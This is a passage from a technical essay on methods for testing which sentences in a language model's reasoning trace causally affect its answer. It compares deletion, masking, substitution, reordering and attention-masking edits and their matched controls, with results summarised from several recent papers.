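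Even agreement on the labels would not make them causal. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues also recorded which earlier steps each step appears to build on in the text, and found that these links did not match the causal dependencies measured inside the model. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) describes a way to test such a link. The researchers delete an earlier step, have the model regenerate a later step without random sampling, and ask another model whether the meaning has changed. If it has, the later step depended on the deleted one.

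A researcher could also skip the categories and have a language model judge directly how much each step matters. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) found that such judgements beat a simple baseline but fall well short of matching measured importance.

### Are the unmarked sentences inert?

S4 states no fact about the pens, but it might still help a model connect S3 with S5. If unmarked sentences help in this way, deleting them as a control will also change the answer.

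Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, looked for steps that are true but contribute little. They took reasoning that Llama-3.1-8B had written for GSM8K problems, deleted some of the steps and the line with the result, and had the model produce the answer again. To measure a step's progress, they used an encoder *E*, a small network that turns text into a vector:

progress of Sₜ = 1 − cos[E(context before Sₜ), E(context including Sₜ)]

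The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so progress is close to 0 if adding the step barely changes the vector. Lee and Yu added this criterion to three others and compared the results with random deletion:

| Steps deleted | Share of steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 82.03% |
| Very similar to the previous step | 15.47% | 84.46% |
| Also those weakly related to the question | 17.06% | 84.38% |
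| Also those with little information for their length | 21.69% | 84.53% |
| Also those with little progress | 72.52% | 76.65% |
| Random steps | 30% | 76.88% |
| Random steps | 50% | 66.72% |

Deleting the low-progress steps, which made up almost three quarters of all steps, lowered accuracy by 5.38 points compared with the full reasoning. Lee and Yu conclude that such steps act as "connective tissue" and carry dependencies that the model needs. But deleting a random half of the steps lowered accuracy by 15.31 points, so the low-progress steps must have mattered much less than average.

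The comparison changes when we count tokens. The low-progress deletion removed 11.18% of the tokens, while deleting 30% of the steps at random removed 21.40% and reduced accuracy by a similar amount. But the 11.18% figure is hard to explain, because the milder edit in the row above removed 20.12% of the tokens while deleting far fewer steps.

Low-progress steps are also probably not the same as the sentences that Fan and colleagues leave unmarked. One of Lee and Yu's examples of a low-progress step, from a human-written solution, repeats that each child's ticket costs $4. The keyword rules would mark it as evidence because it contains a number. Their example of a step with little information for its length is more like S4, which announces a multiplication before doing it. Deleting steps of that kind, along with the similar and weakly related ones, did not lower accuracy. The 5.38-point loss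 may therefore come largely from sentences that the keyword rules would mark as evidence.

In Fan and colleagues' control, deleting unmarked text moved the answer margin by 0.059 on average, compared with 2.069 for deleting all the marked sentences. The unmarked sentences they deleted therefore had little effect on the answer margin when the model read the finished reasoning.

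## Deleting, masking, substituting and reordering sentences

After marking the sentences, the researcher has to stop the model from using them without changing anything else. No edit does this perfectly. The table shows what each edit does to S5 of the pen trace, "So there are 4 × 12 = 48 pens."

| Edit | What the model gets |
|---|---|
| Deletion | S4, then S6, with nothing in between |
| Text masking | "[omitted]" |
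| Neutral substitution | "Let me go on with the next part of the problem." |
| Contradictory substitution | "So there are 3 × 12 = 36 pens." |
| Reordering | S5 itself, but with S7 before it and S2 and S3 after it |
| Attention masking | S5 itself, but later tokens cannot attend to it |

### Deletion

Deleting S5 brings the sentences before it 13 tokens closer to the answer, which may affect how strongly the model attends to them. S7, "That leaves 48 − 6 = 42", now subtracts from a total that no earlier sentence gives. If the model then becomes less sure of 42, the reason may be that it lost evidence or that the trace stopped making sense.

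The figure 48 also survives in S7, so removing the product altogether means deleting a second deduction.

*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* includes a check for damaged text. The researchers delete steps from correct solutions to mathematics problems. They accept a deletion only if the model still reaches the correct answer in at least four of five attempts and still assigns the shortened text a fairly high probability. They base the second condition on perplexity (PPL), which is the exponential of the negative mean log-probability per token, so it is higher for less probable text. For a problem *x*, the full reasoning *o*, the shortened reasoning *T*, and the correct answer *d* stated with no reasoning at all,

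attainability of T = 1 − [PPL(T | x) − PPL(o | x)] / [PPL(d | x) − PPL(o | x)]

The score is 1 if the shortened reasoning is as probable as the full reasoning, and 0 if it is only as probable as an answer with no working. The researchers require a score of at least 0.8. If the full reasoning had a perplexity of 2.0, the answer with no working 12.0 and the shortened reasoning 3.5, the score would be 1 − 1.5/10 = 0.85, and the deletion would pass.

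This check catches text that is odd throughout. It is worse at catching a single broken reference, because perplexity averages over all tokens and one puzzling sentence hardly changes the average of a long trace. Scoring only the sentence after the gap would be more sensitive.

A deletion can also look harmless because the model works out the missing part again before answering. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) removed all the reasoning from the context and had models answer 30 competition mathematics problems, with ten traces per problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 got 46.33% right when it could write before answering, but none when the researchers added "Thus, the answer is" and made it answer at once. With the reasoning intact, the two ways of answering gave almost the same accuracy, 88.00% and 88.67%.

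### Placeholders

Text masking replaces a sentence with a placeholder. This indicates to the model that text is missing, and a placeholder of the same length can keep the other sentences in position. But the placeholder is also text, so it can change the answer by itself.

Chen and colleagues compared masking with removal. In their mathematics experiments, they either replaced every letter in the reasoning with a black square or removed the letters, keeping the digits and symbols in both cases. S5 would become "■■ ■■■■■ ■■■ 4 × 12 = 48 ■■■■." or just "4 × 12 = 48." Masking raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over the baseline, and removal lowered it by 1.3. Chen and colleagues report a standard error of up to 2.9 points for accuracies on this benchmark, so some of the difference may be noise.

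Garcia found a much larger effect by accident. The experiment required correct traces without their answer lines, so Garcia replaced each answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then reversed the sign of its answer on 94 of 100 problems, so its baseline accuracy was 6% before any reasoning was corrupted. When Garcia corrupted the last third of each trace, accuracy rose to 16%. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that those steps had been misleading the model.

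Phi-3-mini reversed the sign on 58 of 100 problems with the same placeholder. Garcia then tried a more neutral one, "The calculation above gives the result." This removed most of the fault in Phi-3-mini, whose accuracy rose from 41% to 90%. Qwen 2.5-7B improved too, and Garcia reports that the extreme artefact disappeared, but the model's accuracy reached only 27.3%, compared with 60.6% when the answer line was in place. The remaining loss may come from the missing answer itself.

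The placeholder was not the only cause of the reversed signs. In another test with 200 problems, Qwen 2.5-7B wrote answers such as −260 instead of 260 even when the answer line was intact:

| Trace | Accuracy, sign counted | Accuracy, sign ignored | Errors that only reversed the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer line intact | 65.5% | 99.0% | 67 of 69 |
| Answer line removed | 32.0% | 99.0% | 134 of 136 |

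Removing the answer line seems to lower the score by 33.5 points under strict marking, but the drop disappears when the sign is ignored. The edit changed how the model wrote its answers but hardly changed which number it reached. Reading a sample of the responses before interpreting the rates would reveal a problem like this.

Placeholders that seem equally neutral can give different results. On 500 grade-school problems, Garcia replaced the answer line with each of three neutral sentences and got accuracies of 75%, 61% and 70%, compared with 95% for the full trace. It makes sense to try several placeholders and report the spread. If the effects of two sentences in the trace differ by less than this spread, the researcher cannot safely say that one matters more.

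When the effect is large, the choice of edit may matter little. On 150 commonsense questions, Qwen 2.5-3B got 82% right with the full trace. Accuracy fell to 35% when Garcia deleted the last step, which contained the answer, and to 32% when a neutral sentence replaced it.

### Neutral and contradictory substitutes

A substitute can preserve the length of the trace and keep it reading like ordinary prose, but a contradictory substitute also adds new evidence. Suppose the researcher changes S5 to "So there are 3 × 12 = 36 pens", and the model's answer changes from 42 to 30. The answer may have changed because the model lost the old product, or because it now has the correct one and only needs to subtract 6.

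*Recompute or Reuse?* gives an example of substitution from a vision-language model, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking. When Fan and colleagues replaced the outdated evidence with evidence from the current image, the model gave the current answer. It gave the same answer when they only deleted the outdated evidence, so the new evidence was not necessary in this case. Their protocol includes masked and substituted traces, but they report only individual examples like this one and no overall results for either edit.

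*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses both a neutral and a contradictory edit. For each model and dataset, the researchers took 50 responses in which the model was correct. They replaced the reasoning with "..." in one version and introduced a mistake that implied the opposite answer in the other. If a model kept its answer with the dots but changed it with the mistake, that would mean it can answer without the reasoning but follows the reasoning when it is there. The contradictory edit alone could not show that the model needed the original text.

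*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) uses a milder approach, adding a random nonzero offset between −3 and 3 to the numbers in a step. S5 might become "So there are 5 × 14 = 47 pens." The wording and the number of tokens stay almost the same, which largely avoids the broken flow and shifted positions that deletion causes. But the new sentence is false arithmetic, and the model may react to the error as well as to the loss of the original numbers.

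When the trace and the question conflict, random offsets can also accidentally add evidence for the current answer to the trace. If all six offsets are equally likely, S2 has a one in six chance of becoming "There are 3 boxes", which is the new fact. The researcher can easily exclude such values in advance.

Steps without numbers can't be offset, so *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* deletes them instead. In the pen trace, S4 would be deleted, while S5 would stay with different numbers. If S5 then appeared more important than S4, the reason might be that wrong numbers disrupt the answer more than a missing step does. It is safer to compare steps that received the same kind of edit.

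Neutral substitutes avoid false evidence, but they can still affect the model. Fan and colleagues tested one in conversations where the model had to answer a follow-up question. They filled the earlier part of the conversation with a repeated sentence saying, in effect, that the model had considered an earlier context whose visual details were not evidence for the current image. They compared this with a conversation with no such history.

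The neutral history changed the current-answer rate by less than 0.8 points when the follow-up repeated the original question. When the follow-up required a new calculation, such as doubling the quantity, the rate of correct results fell by 5.93 points where the model had earlier switched to the current answer and by 2.95 points where it had kept the prior answer. The filler contained no outdated facts, so these drops must have another cause, such as the extra length or the odd repetition. The filler was not entirely neutral either, because it included instructions about what to disregard.

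Replacing the reasoning with random words can lower or raise accuracy compared with removing it. Chen and colleagues replaced each word of the reasoning with a random word from the same reasoning. On graduate-level science questions with four options, OLMo-3.1-32B got 35.86% right with no reasoning and 22.22% with the random words, while DeepSeek-V3.1 scored about the same either way (46.97% and 47.47%). On programming problems, the random words raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 0% to 20.59%, perhaps because they still included useful terms from the original reasoning.

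A substitute sentence that fits the surrounding text should cause less disturbance. This is one argument for on-policy replacements, which are sentences the model could have written itself at that point.

### Reordering

Deleting a sentence can show that the model used its content, but not whether the order of the sentences mattered, because deletion removes the content and its position together. Reordering keeps all the sentences, so the length and the stated facts stay the same.

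Fan and colleagues reversed the order of the evidence-bearing sentences. If the other sentences stay in place, the pen trace becomes:

S1, S7, S6, S4, S5, S3, S2, S8

"That leaves 48 − 6 = 42" now comes before any explanation of where 48 came from, and the number of boxes appears just before the final answer. As a control, Fan and colleagues reordered only the sentences they had not marked as evidence.

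Reversing the evidence moved the answer margin towards the current answer by an average of 0.449 compared with the intact trace and 0.317 compared with the control. Each shift was positive in 14 of the 16 models, though not the same 14. In free writing, the current-answer rate rose by 5.84 points and the prior-answer rate fell by 7.55 points compared with the intact trace.

The average hides large differences between models. All the figures below are shifts in the answer margin:

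| Model | Reversed evidence against intact trace | Reversed evidence against reordered other sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | +1.378 | +0.673 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct | +1.141 | +0.808 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.045 | +0.044 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B Instruct | −0.138 | −0.155 |

When Fan and colleagues moved only the other sentences, about half of the shift still occurred for Gemma-4-31B, so disorder of any kind seems to weaken the trace for this model. The order of the evidence made little difference for the four Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models.

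Deleting the evidence moved the margin by 2.069 on average, more than four times as much as reversing it, so these sentences keep most of their influence when their order is reversed. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model reuses an organised path from premises to answer, and that the organisation makes the path easier to reuse. The result fits that account, but reversal also moves the last deductions away from the end of the trace. S7, where the model reaches 42, moves from just before S8 to near the beginning. If models give more weight to recent text, this move could weaken the prior answer even if the logical order did not matter. Shuffling the premises while keeping the last deduction in place would help separate the two explanations.

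Chen and colleagues also tested order, by shuffling the lines of reasoning traces at random and having the model answer immediately. Accuracy changed as follows:

| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 78.00% → 78.00% | 55.91% → 46.31% | 58.08% → 55.56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.33% → 90.94% | 50.25% → 43.38% | 71.21% → 71.21% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.67% → 89.67% | 63.48% → 61.03% | 78.79% → 78.79% |

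They summarise this as a loss of less than 0.5 points across all models and subjects. That is right for mathematics, but programming scores fell by 2.45 to 9.60 points, and OLMo also lost 2.52 points on science. Programming is probably different because the reasoning often contains draft code, which no longer works when its lines are in random order.

The mathematics results do not contradict those of Fan and colleagues. The shuffled traces still contained the stated answer, so a model could find it wherever it appeared. The traces also agreed with the question, and accuracy is a coarser measure than the margin Fan and colleagues used.

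### Attention masking

Attention masking works by changing the attention weights. In each layer, the network computes a raw score L(q, k) for how strongly a token at position *q* should attend to an earlier position *k*. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. To block access, the researcher adds a mask M before this step:

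M(q, k) = −∞ if *q* is one of the later tokens and *k* is in the blocked text, and 0 otherwise

attention weights of q = softmax[L(q, ·) + causal mask + M(q, ·)]

The standard causal mask prevents tokens from attending to later positions. The exponential of −∞ is 0, so the blocked positions receive no weight.

Suppose a token in the answer can attend to only three positions, one in S5, one in S7 and one in the question, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. The attention weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Masking S5 changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27. S7 and the question each receive about three times as much weight, so masking has a side effect too, even though it changes no words or positions.

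A more serious problem is that information can leak through cached states. If the mask applies only to the answer, the answer can still draw on information from S5 through the cached states of S7. The researcher therefore has to block S5 for every later token while the model processes those tokens, because adding the mask afterwards would leave the old cached states unchanged. Even a complete mask leaves the figure 48 visible in the text of S7.

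Fan and colleagues avoided this last problem by masking the whole trace. Their method, the Fresh-State Attention Firewall, adds a new user request to answer the same question using only the current image. In every layer, it blocks attention to the old trace from both the request and the new answer. They tested it on 1,800 cases from five Qwen models and compared it with ordinary continuation from the trace:

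| | Ordinary continuation | With the firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Current-answer rate | 35.28% | 53.61% |
| Prior-answer rate | 39.22% | 3.67% |
| Responses that matched neither answer | 26.06% | 43.17% |
| Mean answer margin | −5.49 | +2.97 |

The firewall almost eliminated the prior answer, but current answers rose by only about half as much as prior answers fell. It also made some correct responses wrong. Of the 625 cases where the model had already given only the current answer, 82.40% stayed correct. The 256-token response limit may explain some of the failures, since a model that has to start again needs more tokens to reason.

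Fan and colleagues tested whether the new request could have caused the improvement without the mask, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and fixed rules to mark the answers. The request alone raised the current-answer rate by 3.00 points (95% confidence interval −2.25 to 8.24) and the prior-answer rate by 19.48 points, so the mask was evidently needed for the improvement.

They also tested a narrower mask on the same model, which blocked the trace only for the tokens of the new answer. The request could still read the trace. With a language model as the judge, the changes from ordinary continuation were:

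| Mask on Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Current-answer rate (points) | Prior-answer rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| New answer only | −2.62 | −35.21 |
| Request and new answer | +18.73 | −31.46 |

Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to leakage through the cached states of the request. That route exists, and the narrower mask clearly failed to restore the current answer. But the prior-answer rate fell slightly more with the narrower mask, when it should have fallen less if the leak had mainly carried the prior answer. The leaked information may have disrupted the current answer without restoring the prior one.

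The firewall treats the trace as a single block, so it is too broad for testing individual sentences. The same formula also works when the blocked text is a single sentence. Bogdan and colleagues suppress attention to one sentence at a time and measure the effect on each later sentence. All such methods require access to the network's attention computation, whereas deleting or replacing text works with any model that accepts an edited trace.

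### Choosing an edit

Any of these edits may give the model text or attention patterns that were rare in training. Using two edits with different side effects rules out some explanations. If deleting S5 shifts the margin about as much as replacing it with a neutral 13-token sentence, the shorter trace is unlikely to be the cause. The missing total in S7 could still be the cause, because both edits leave that gap.

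| Edit | What else it changes | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Shortens the trace, shifts positions and breaks references | A first test of whether a sentence or group of sentences supports the answer |
| Text masking | Adds a placeholder that can alter how the model answers | Checking a deletion while marking the gap, with several placeholders |
| Neutral substitution | Adds text that may seem out of place or distract the model | Checking a deletion while keeping the length about the same |
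| Contradictory substitution | Adds new evidence, and sometimes a visible error | Testing whether the model follows what a sentence states |
| Reordering | Puts conclusions before premises and changes which sentences are near the answer | Testing whether order matters when the content stays the same |
| Attention masking | Gives other tokens more weight, and leaks if later tokens have read the sentence | Blocking access without changing the text, in models with accessible internals |

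## Matching the control by sentence count or token length

Deleting text also shortens the trace and can leave a gap in it, so researchers run a control that removes a similar amount of other text. Subtracting the control's effect from the original deletion's effect estimates how much of the change in the answer comes from the lost evidence.

### The subtraction

Call the intact trace N, the trace without the evidence E, and the trace without a matched amount of other text C. With *m* as the answer margin, the effect left after the subtraction is

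[m(E) − m(N)] − [m(C) − m(N)] = m(E) − m(C)

The intact trace cancels out when one shift is subtracted from the other, but both shifts are still worth reporting. A difference of 0.5 could come from shifts of 0.6 and 0.1, or 3.0 and 2.5. In the second case, the model is probably reacting to damage of almost any kind.

In count matching, the ablation and the control remove the same number of sentences. This also keeps the number of gaps similar, but one edit may remove far more tokens than the other. In length matching, both edits remove about the same number of tokens, but the shortened traces may differ in their number of sentences and gaps.

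Only S1 and S4 in the pen trace can serve as a control, because S8 states the answer and the rest count as evidence under the rules.

| Evidence removed | Control removed | Sentences | Tokens | What matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S5, S7 | S1, S4 | 2 and 2 | 24 and 14 | count |
| S5 | S1, S4 | 1 and 2 | 13 and 14 | length |
| S2, S3 | S1, S4 | 2 and 2 | 13 and 14 | both |
| S2, S3, S5, S6, S7 | S1, S4 | 5 and 2 | 43 and 14 | neither |

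Suppose every deleted token moved the margin by 0.01 towards the current answer, whatever its content. Deleting S5 and S7 would then move the margin by 0.24, and deleting S1 and S4 would move it by 0.14. The comparison matched by sentence count would show an effect of 0.10 for the evidence, although the content made no difference.

Length matching can also err in the other direction. Deleting S5 breaks the text in one place, while deleting the control sentences, S1 and S4, removes the opening and breaks the text again later. If models react mainly to broken text, the control does more damage than the test edit, and subtracting its effect understates the importance of the evidence.

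### When the other text runs out

Deleting all five evidence-bearing sentences removes 43 tokens, but a control has only 14 tokens available to delete, so it cannot match that length. The simplest remedy is to delete less evidence, such as S5 alone or S2 and S3. But the remaining evidence may be enough to support the prior answer, so a small effect would not show that the evidence is unimportant.

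The researcher could instead exclude traces that have too little other text. The pen trace would drop out, and the results would apply to wordier traces, with more planning and more expressions of doubt. Anyone who does this should report how many traces they excluded and which models produced them.

Padding lets the researcher keep such cases. After deleting the 43 tokens, the researcher adds 29 tokens of neutral text, so that both edited traces are 14 tokens shorter than the original. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) goes further and replaces the whole chain of thought with filler of the same length. But filler can change answers by itself, as Garcia's placeholders did, and in the 43-token example only one of the two edited traces would contain it.

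If none of these is practical, the researcher can keep the imperfect control and report the shortfall, for example that the control removed 14 tokens and the test edit removed 43.

Fan and colleagues matched the control by token length. Their program puts the unmarked sentences in a random order, fixed in advance for each case, and deletes them one by one until it has removed as many tokens as the evidence had. To match S5, it would delete both S1 and S4, because the first deletion removes only 7 of the 13 tokens needed. To match all the evidence in the pen trace, it would delete the same two sentences and still be 29 tokens short.

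Fan and colleagues do not say what they did when there was too little unmarked text for a matched control. Their results cover all 4,159 eligible instances, so they did not exclude these cases. Since their rules mark every sentence that contains a number, many of the controls probably removed less text than the evidence deletions did.

A rough calculation suggests that this difference in size cannot explain their main result. The control moved the margin by 0.059 on average. If every control had been as small as the one in the pen trace, and the effect grew in proportion to the tokens removed, a control with as many tokens as the evidence would have moved the margin by about 0.18, compared with 2.069 for deleting the evidence. But the effect may not grow in proportion, because deleting three quarters of a trace may do a kind of damage that deleting a quarter does not.

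They also describe count-matched controls, but show one in only a single example. In that example, which used Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, deleting all the evidence switched the preference to the current answer, but neither a count-matched nor a length-matched deletion did.

### What happened when the evidence was gone

After each edit, the models continued from the shortened trace and the sentence about checking the figure again. The rates below weight each of the 16 models equally.

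| Trace | Current answer | Prior answer | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 14.32% | 78.77% | 1.44% | 8.35% |
| Length-matched control | 15.78% | 77.14% | 1.47% | 8.55% |
| Evidence removed | 59.54% | 14.55% | 0.60% | 26.50% |

The control barely changed what the models wrote. Compared with the control, removing the evidence raised the current-answer rate by 43.76 points and lowered the prior-answer rate by 62.58 points.

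The margin shows the same pattern. After subtracting the control's effect, 2.010 of the 2.069 shift towards the current answer remained. The difference from the control was positive in all 16 models, from 0.911 for the base version of Gemma-4-12B to 3.152 for the instruction-tuned Gemma-4-31B. The control alone moved the margin by between −0.064 and +0.232, so its largest effect was about a quarter of the smallest effect of the evidence.

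Because the effect appears in every model, it is strong evidence that the marked sentences, taken together, matter far more than the other text. It does not show which of their properties matters, and models respond differently once the evidence is removed. Gemma-4-31B had the largest margin shift but the smallest gain in current answers, 25.45 points, presumably because it already gave the current answer more often than most models.

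The two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B also show that dropping the old answer does not always mean finding the new one. Compared with the control, the thinking version gave the prior answer 84.65 points less often and the current answer 35.39 points more often. For the instruction-tuned version, the drop was smaller (72.95 points) but the rise was larger (42.27 points).

### Why only 59.54% recovered

The models had answered all these questions correctly without the old reasoning, so one might expect the current-answer rate to approach 100% once the misleading evidence was removed.

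One reason it does not is that Fan and colleagues left the answer statement in place. After the same edit, the pen trace would read "Let me read the question carefully. Multiply first, then subtract. The answer is 42." Copying that last sentence could explain many of the 14.55% of responses that gave the prior answer, but not the 26.50% that gave neither.

Damage to the text may explain some of the other changed answers. The model has to continue a reply that contains a plan and a result with no working in between. It may try to reconstruct the missing steps and reach a different answer.

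But 100% is probably the wrong benchmark. Fan and colleagues took conversations without the old reasoning, in which the model had already answered correctly, and repeated the question. Only 54.80% of the new responses matched the current answer in cases where the model had also overcome the old reasoning when it was present, and 56.77% in cases where it had not. With the firewall, which blocked the whole trace, the rate was also only 53.61%.

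These experiments used different prompts, and the firewall experiment also used different cases, so their results cannot serve as the missing baseline. They do suggest that much of the 40-point gap is unrelated to old evidence. A better baseline would use the same cases, follow-up sentence and response limit, but no trace.

In the conversations without old reasoning, fewer than 1% of the new responses matched the prior answer, compared with 14.55% after the evidence deletion. Something left in the trace probably still pushes the model toward the prior answer in some cases.

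### Long traces and short ones

Matching the amount of text removed does not establish whether longer traces are more persuasive in general. Fan and colleagues measured each trace in characters, excluding its answer statement. They then divided each model's cases into four equal groups by length, grouping each model separately so that the wordiest models would not fill the longest group.

When the old reasoning appeared as a finished reply and the user asked the question again, the prior-answer rate was 31.07% for the shortest quarter of traces and 45.87% for the longest. In a regression that allowed for differences between models and datasets, an increase of one standard deviation in log(1 + length) was associated with a prior-answer rate 11.85 points higher (p = 0.0011).

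Length did not explain the effect of removing the evidence, which was stronger than the effect of the length-matched control in all four groups. Fan and colleagues also checked seven measures of the effects of removing and reordering evidence, and none changed significantly with length.

This comparison is observational, because nobody lengthened or shortened the same trace. Models may write more about harder questions, on which they would also struggle to work out a new answer. There may also be a trend even though none was significant, since some of the groups are small, with only about 15 cases each for the base version of Gemma-4-12B. Fan and colleagues say that the analysis does not rule out a causal role for length.

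### Position, numbers and mentions of the answer

In the pen trace, S1 comes first, S4 is in the middle, and S5 and S7 are near the end. If a model relies more on recent text, deleting S5 and S7 would have a larger effect than deleting S1 and S4 for that reason alone.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) isolates the effect of position by removing equal shares of a trace from different places. When the share is 10%, it removes the first 10% of the tokens, the stretch from 45% to 55%, or the last 10%. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) keeps position nearly constant by comparing a cut at a marked step with a cut two steps away. It also compares the marked step with a random one. In a short trace, the step two away may also be evidence. For example, S5 is two sentences before S7.

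Numbers are harder to match because Fan and colleagues' control can never remove a sentence that contains one. Deleting all the evidence removes every number in the trace except those in the answer statement. Their comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of losing relevant numbers from the effect of losing numbers in general.

Two evidence sentences in the pen trace match more closely. S2, "There are 4 boxes", and S6, "6 pens are broken", each have 6 tokens and one number, but only S2 is out of date. If deleting S2 moves the margin further towards 30 than deleting S6 does, neither length nor the presence of a number can explain the difference. The sentences also differ in position, so a researcher would need many such pairs to average out its effect.

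The edits should also remove the same number of mentions of the answer. Deleting S5 and S7 removes one of the two places where the trace gives 42, while deleting S1 and S4 removes neither. Garcia's program deletes a closing sentence of the form "The answer is [number]", but this would not solve the problem because the 42 in S7 would remain. A researcher could instead keep S7 and delete only evidence that does not mention the answer.

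Each extra property that the control must match leaves fewer sentences to choose from. Some researchers avoid the problem by taking the control from anywhere in the trace. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) scores stretches of text and deletes equal numbers of tokens from high-scoring, randomly chosen and low-scoring stretches. It also removes the final answer before the model, Qwen3-4B, answers again.

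Deleting the high-scoring stretches reduced correctness by 1.5% more than random deletion on one set of mathematics problems and by 1.1% more on another. Blocking attention to the high-scoring stretches, instead of deleting them, also did more damage than blocking attention to random ones, so the shortening was not responsible. A random control always has enough text to remove, but it also removes some of the important sentences, so the comparison understates the effect of the high-scoring text. Differences this small would be weak evidence in any case.

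### Filling the history with "Acknowledged"

Researchers can also match length by filling the gap an edit leaves. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, with conversations in which the user reveals a task piece by piece. They edited the model's whole replies rather than single sentences of reasoning, but the problem of length is the same.

Researchers took finished conversations from five models on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and database queries. They replaced every model reply before the last with "Acknowledged", kept the user's messages, and had the model write its last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, this raised the score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041).

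The edit also made the conversations much shorter, which might itself have helped. In a second version, the researchers repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. They picked 300 conversations for this test, ten for each combination of model and task, before seeing any length-matched results. They obtained usable results for 264.

| Comparison | Difference in score | 95% confidence interval |
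|---|---|---|
| Short replacement against original | +0.069 | 0.024 to 0.115 |
| Length-matched replacement against original | +0.068 | 0.027 to 0.110 |
| Length-matched against short replacement | −0.001 | −0.039 to 0.035 |

Restoring the length left the gain almost unchanged, so a shorter context is unlikely to be the main cause. However, the last interval is wide enough to include a length effect about half as large as the gain. Li, Li and colleagues also note that they counted space-separated words rather than each model's tokens, and that the filler, which unlike ordinary text repeats a single word many times, forms a very regular pattern.

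The average combines effects in opposite directions. In the full set, the short replacement raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calling software functions and lowered them by 0.133 on programming tasks. On tasks graded only as right or wrong, it turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. A programming task may depend on code from an earlier reply, so the "neutral" edit can delete code the model needs.

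They then took 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once, and replaced one reply at a time with the short "Acknowledged", without matching the original reply's length. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result.

The experiment also needs a control that replays each conversation without an edit, to show how much of the improvement comes from variation between runs. The researchers had chosen conversations with poor results, and some might have improved on a second attempt with nothing edited. When they repeated the tests behind 60 of the largest effects twice more, only 43 stayed in the same category (better, worse or unchanged) in all three runs.

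### Half a trace, another trace and a summary

Li, Shi and Li (2026) used several controls side by side in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*. They gave models questions from the HotpotQA and MuSiQue datasets, which require combining facts from different paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning once. The researchers stored this reasoning, then supplied altered versions along with the paragraphs and asked for a short answer.

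The table gives the percentage of answers from two sizes of Qwen3 that exactly matched the reference answer. The row for half the steps comes from a separate run, in which the scores for the model's own trace differed by at most 0.3 points.

| Trace supplied | HotpotQA, 4B | HotpotQA, 14B | MuSiQue, 4B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 48.0 | 53.1 | 29.9 | 35.9 |
| Own, without a random half of its steps | 46.8 | 50.5 | 27.7 | 34.1 |
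| Summary of the relevant facts, same length | 47.5 | 51.6 | 32.6 | 38.1 |
| Placeholder only | 41.8 | 43.7 | 18.2 | 25.6 |
| Trace from another question, same length | 7.2 | 8.7 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Removing a random half of the steps lowered scores by at most 2.7 points across six models and both datasets, while removing the entire trace lowered them by 4.4 to 15.5 points. If someone removes half the steps because they seem important, the loss should clearly exceed the loss from removing a random half.

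This control matches the number of steps but not their length, so it depends on how the model divides its text. Li, Shi and Li could not use it for DeepSeek-V4-Pro because about 90% of that model's traces were a single line, and removing "half" of the steps would have removed everything.

The trace from another question has the right length and reads like normal reasoning, but accuracy was far lower with it than with no trace, presumably because the models followed its irrelevant conclusion. Using it as the baseline would greatly overstate the value of the model's own trace. For the 4B model on HotpotQA, the estimate would be 40.8 points, compared with 6.2 using the placeholder. A good control has to match the length without suggesting an answer.

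The summary instead keeps the facts and drops the model's reasoning. Its sentences are copied from the relevant paragraphs and cut to the length of the model's own trace. It did about as well as the trace on HotpotQA and 2.2 to 2.7 points better on MuSiQue, so the facts alone can replace the trace on these questions. But the researchers used the dataset's annotations to pick the sentences, while the model had to select the relevant information itself.

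To test single steps, they took cases where the model had answered correctly and deleted the step most similar to a relevant sentence from the source paragraphs. This made between 5.4% and 16.3% of the answers wrong, depending on the model and dataset. As a control, they had a small model paraphrase the whole trace while keeping its names and numbers. Subtracting the answers that the paraphrase made wrong left between 3.7% and 11.7%.

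The paraphrase shows how sensitive the model is to wording, but it removes nothing, so it cannot account for the effects of shortening the trace. It also failed often on the largest model, Qwen3-32B, where only 118 of 1,014 HotpotQA cases had a paraphrase that kept all the names and numbers.

To check the effect of length, Li, Shi and Li removed the whole trace again, this time masking its cached states instead of deleting it, so that every position stayed the same. Masking and deletion gave accuracies within 1.5 points of each other for the 4B and 14B models. Shorter input and shifted positions therefore explain little of the drop in accuracy.

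All these results measure accuracy, mostly in cases where the trace and the paragraphs agree. The researchers also edited the paragraphs to contradict the stored trace. Models then either continued from the trace as their own thinking or received the trace in a new request, followed by the paragraphs.

When the trace and the current paragraphs agreed, removing the trace lowered gpt-oss-20b's accuracy on HotpotQA by 4.7 points, whether the model continued from its own thinking or received a new request. When they conflicted, the model followed the paragraphs in 24.0% of cases in the first arrangement and 78.0% in the second. The order of the text explains much of this gap for some models. Gemma4-E4B followed the paragraphs 36.4 points less often when they came before the trace in the new request. This is another reason to use the same arrangement for the test edit and its control.
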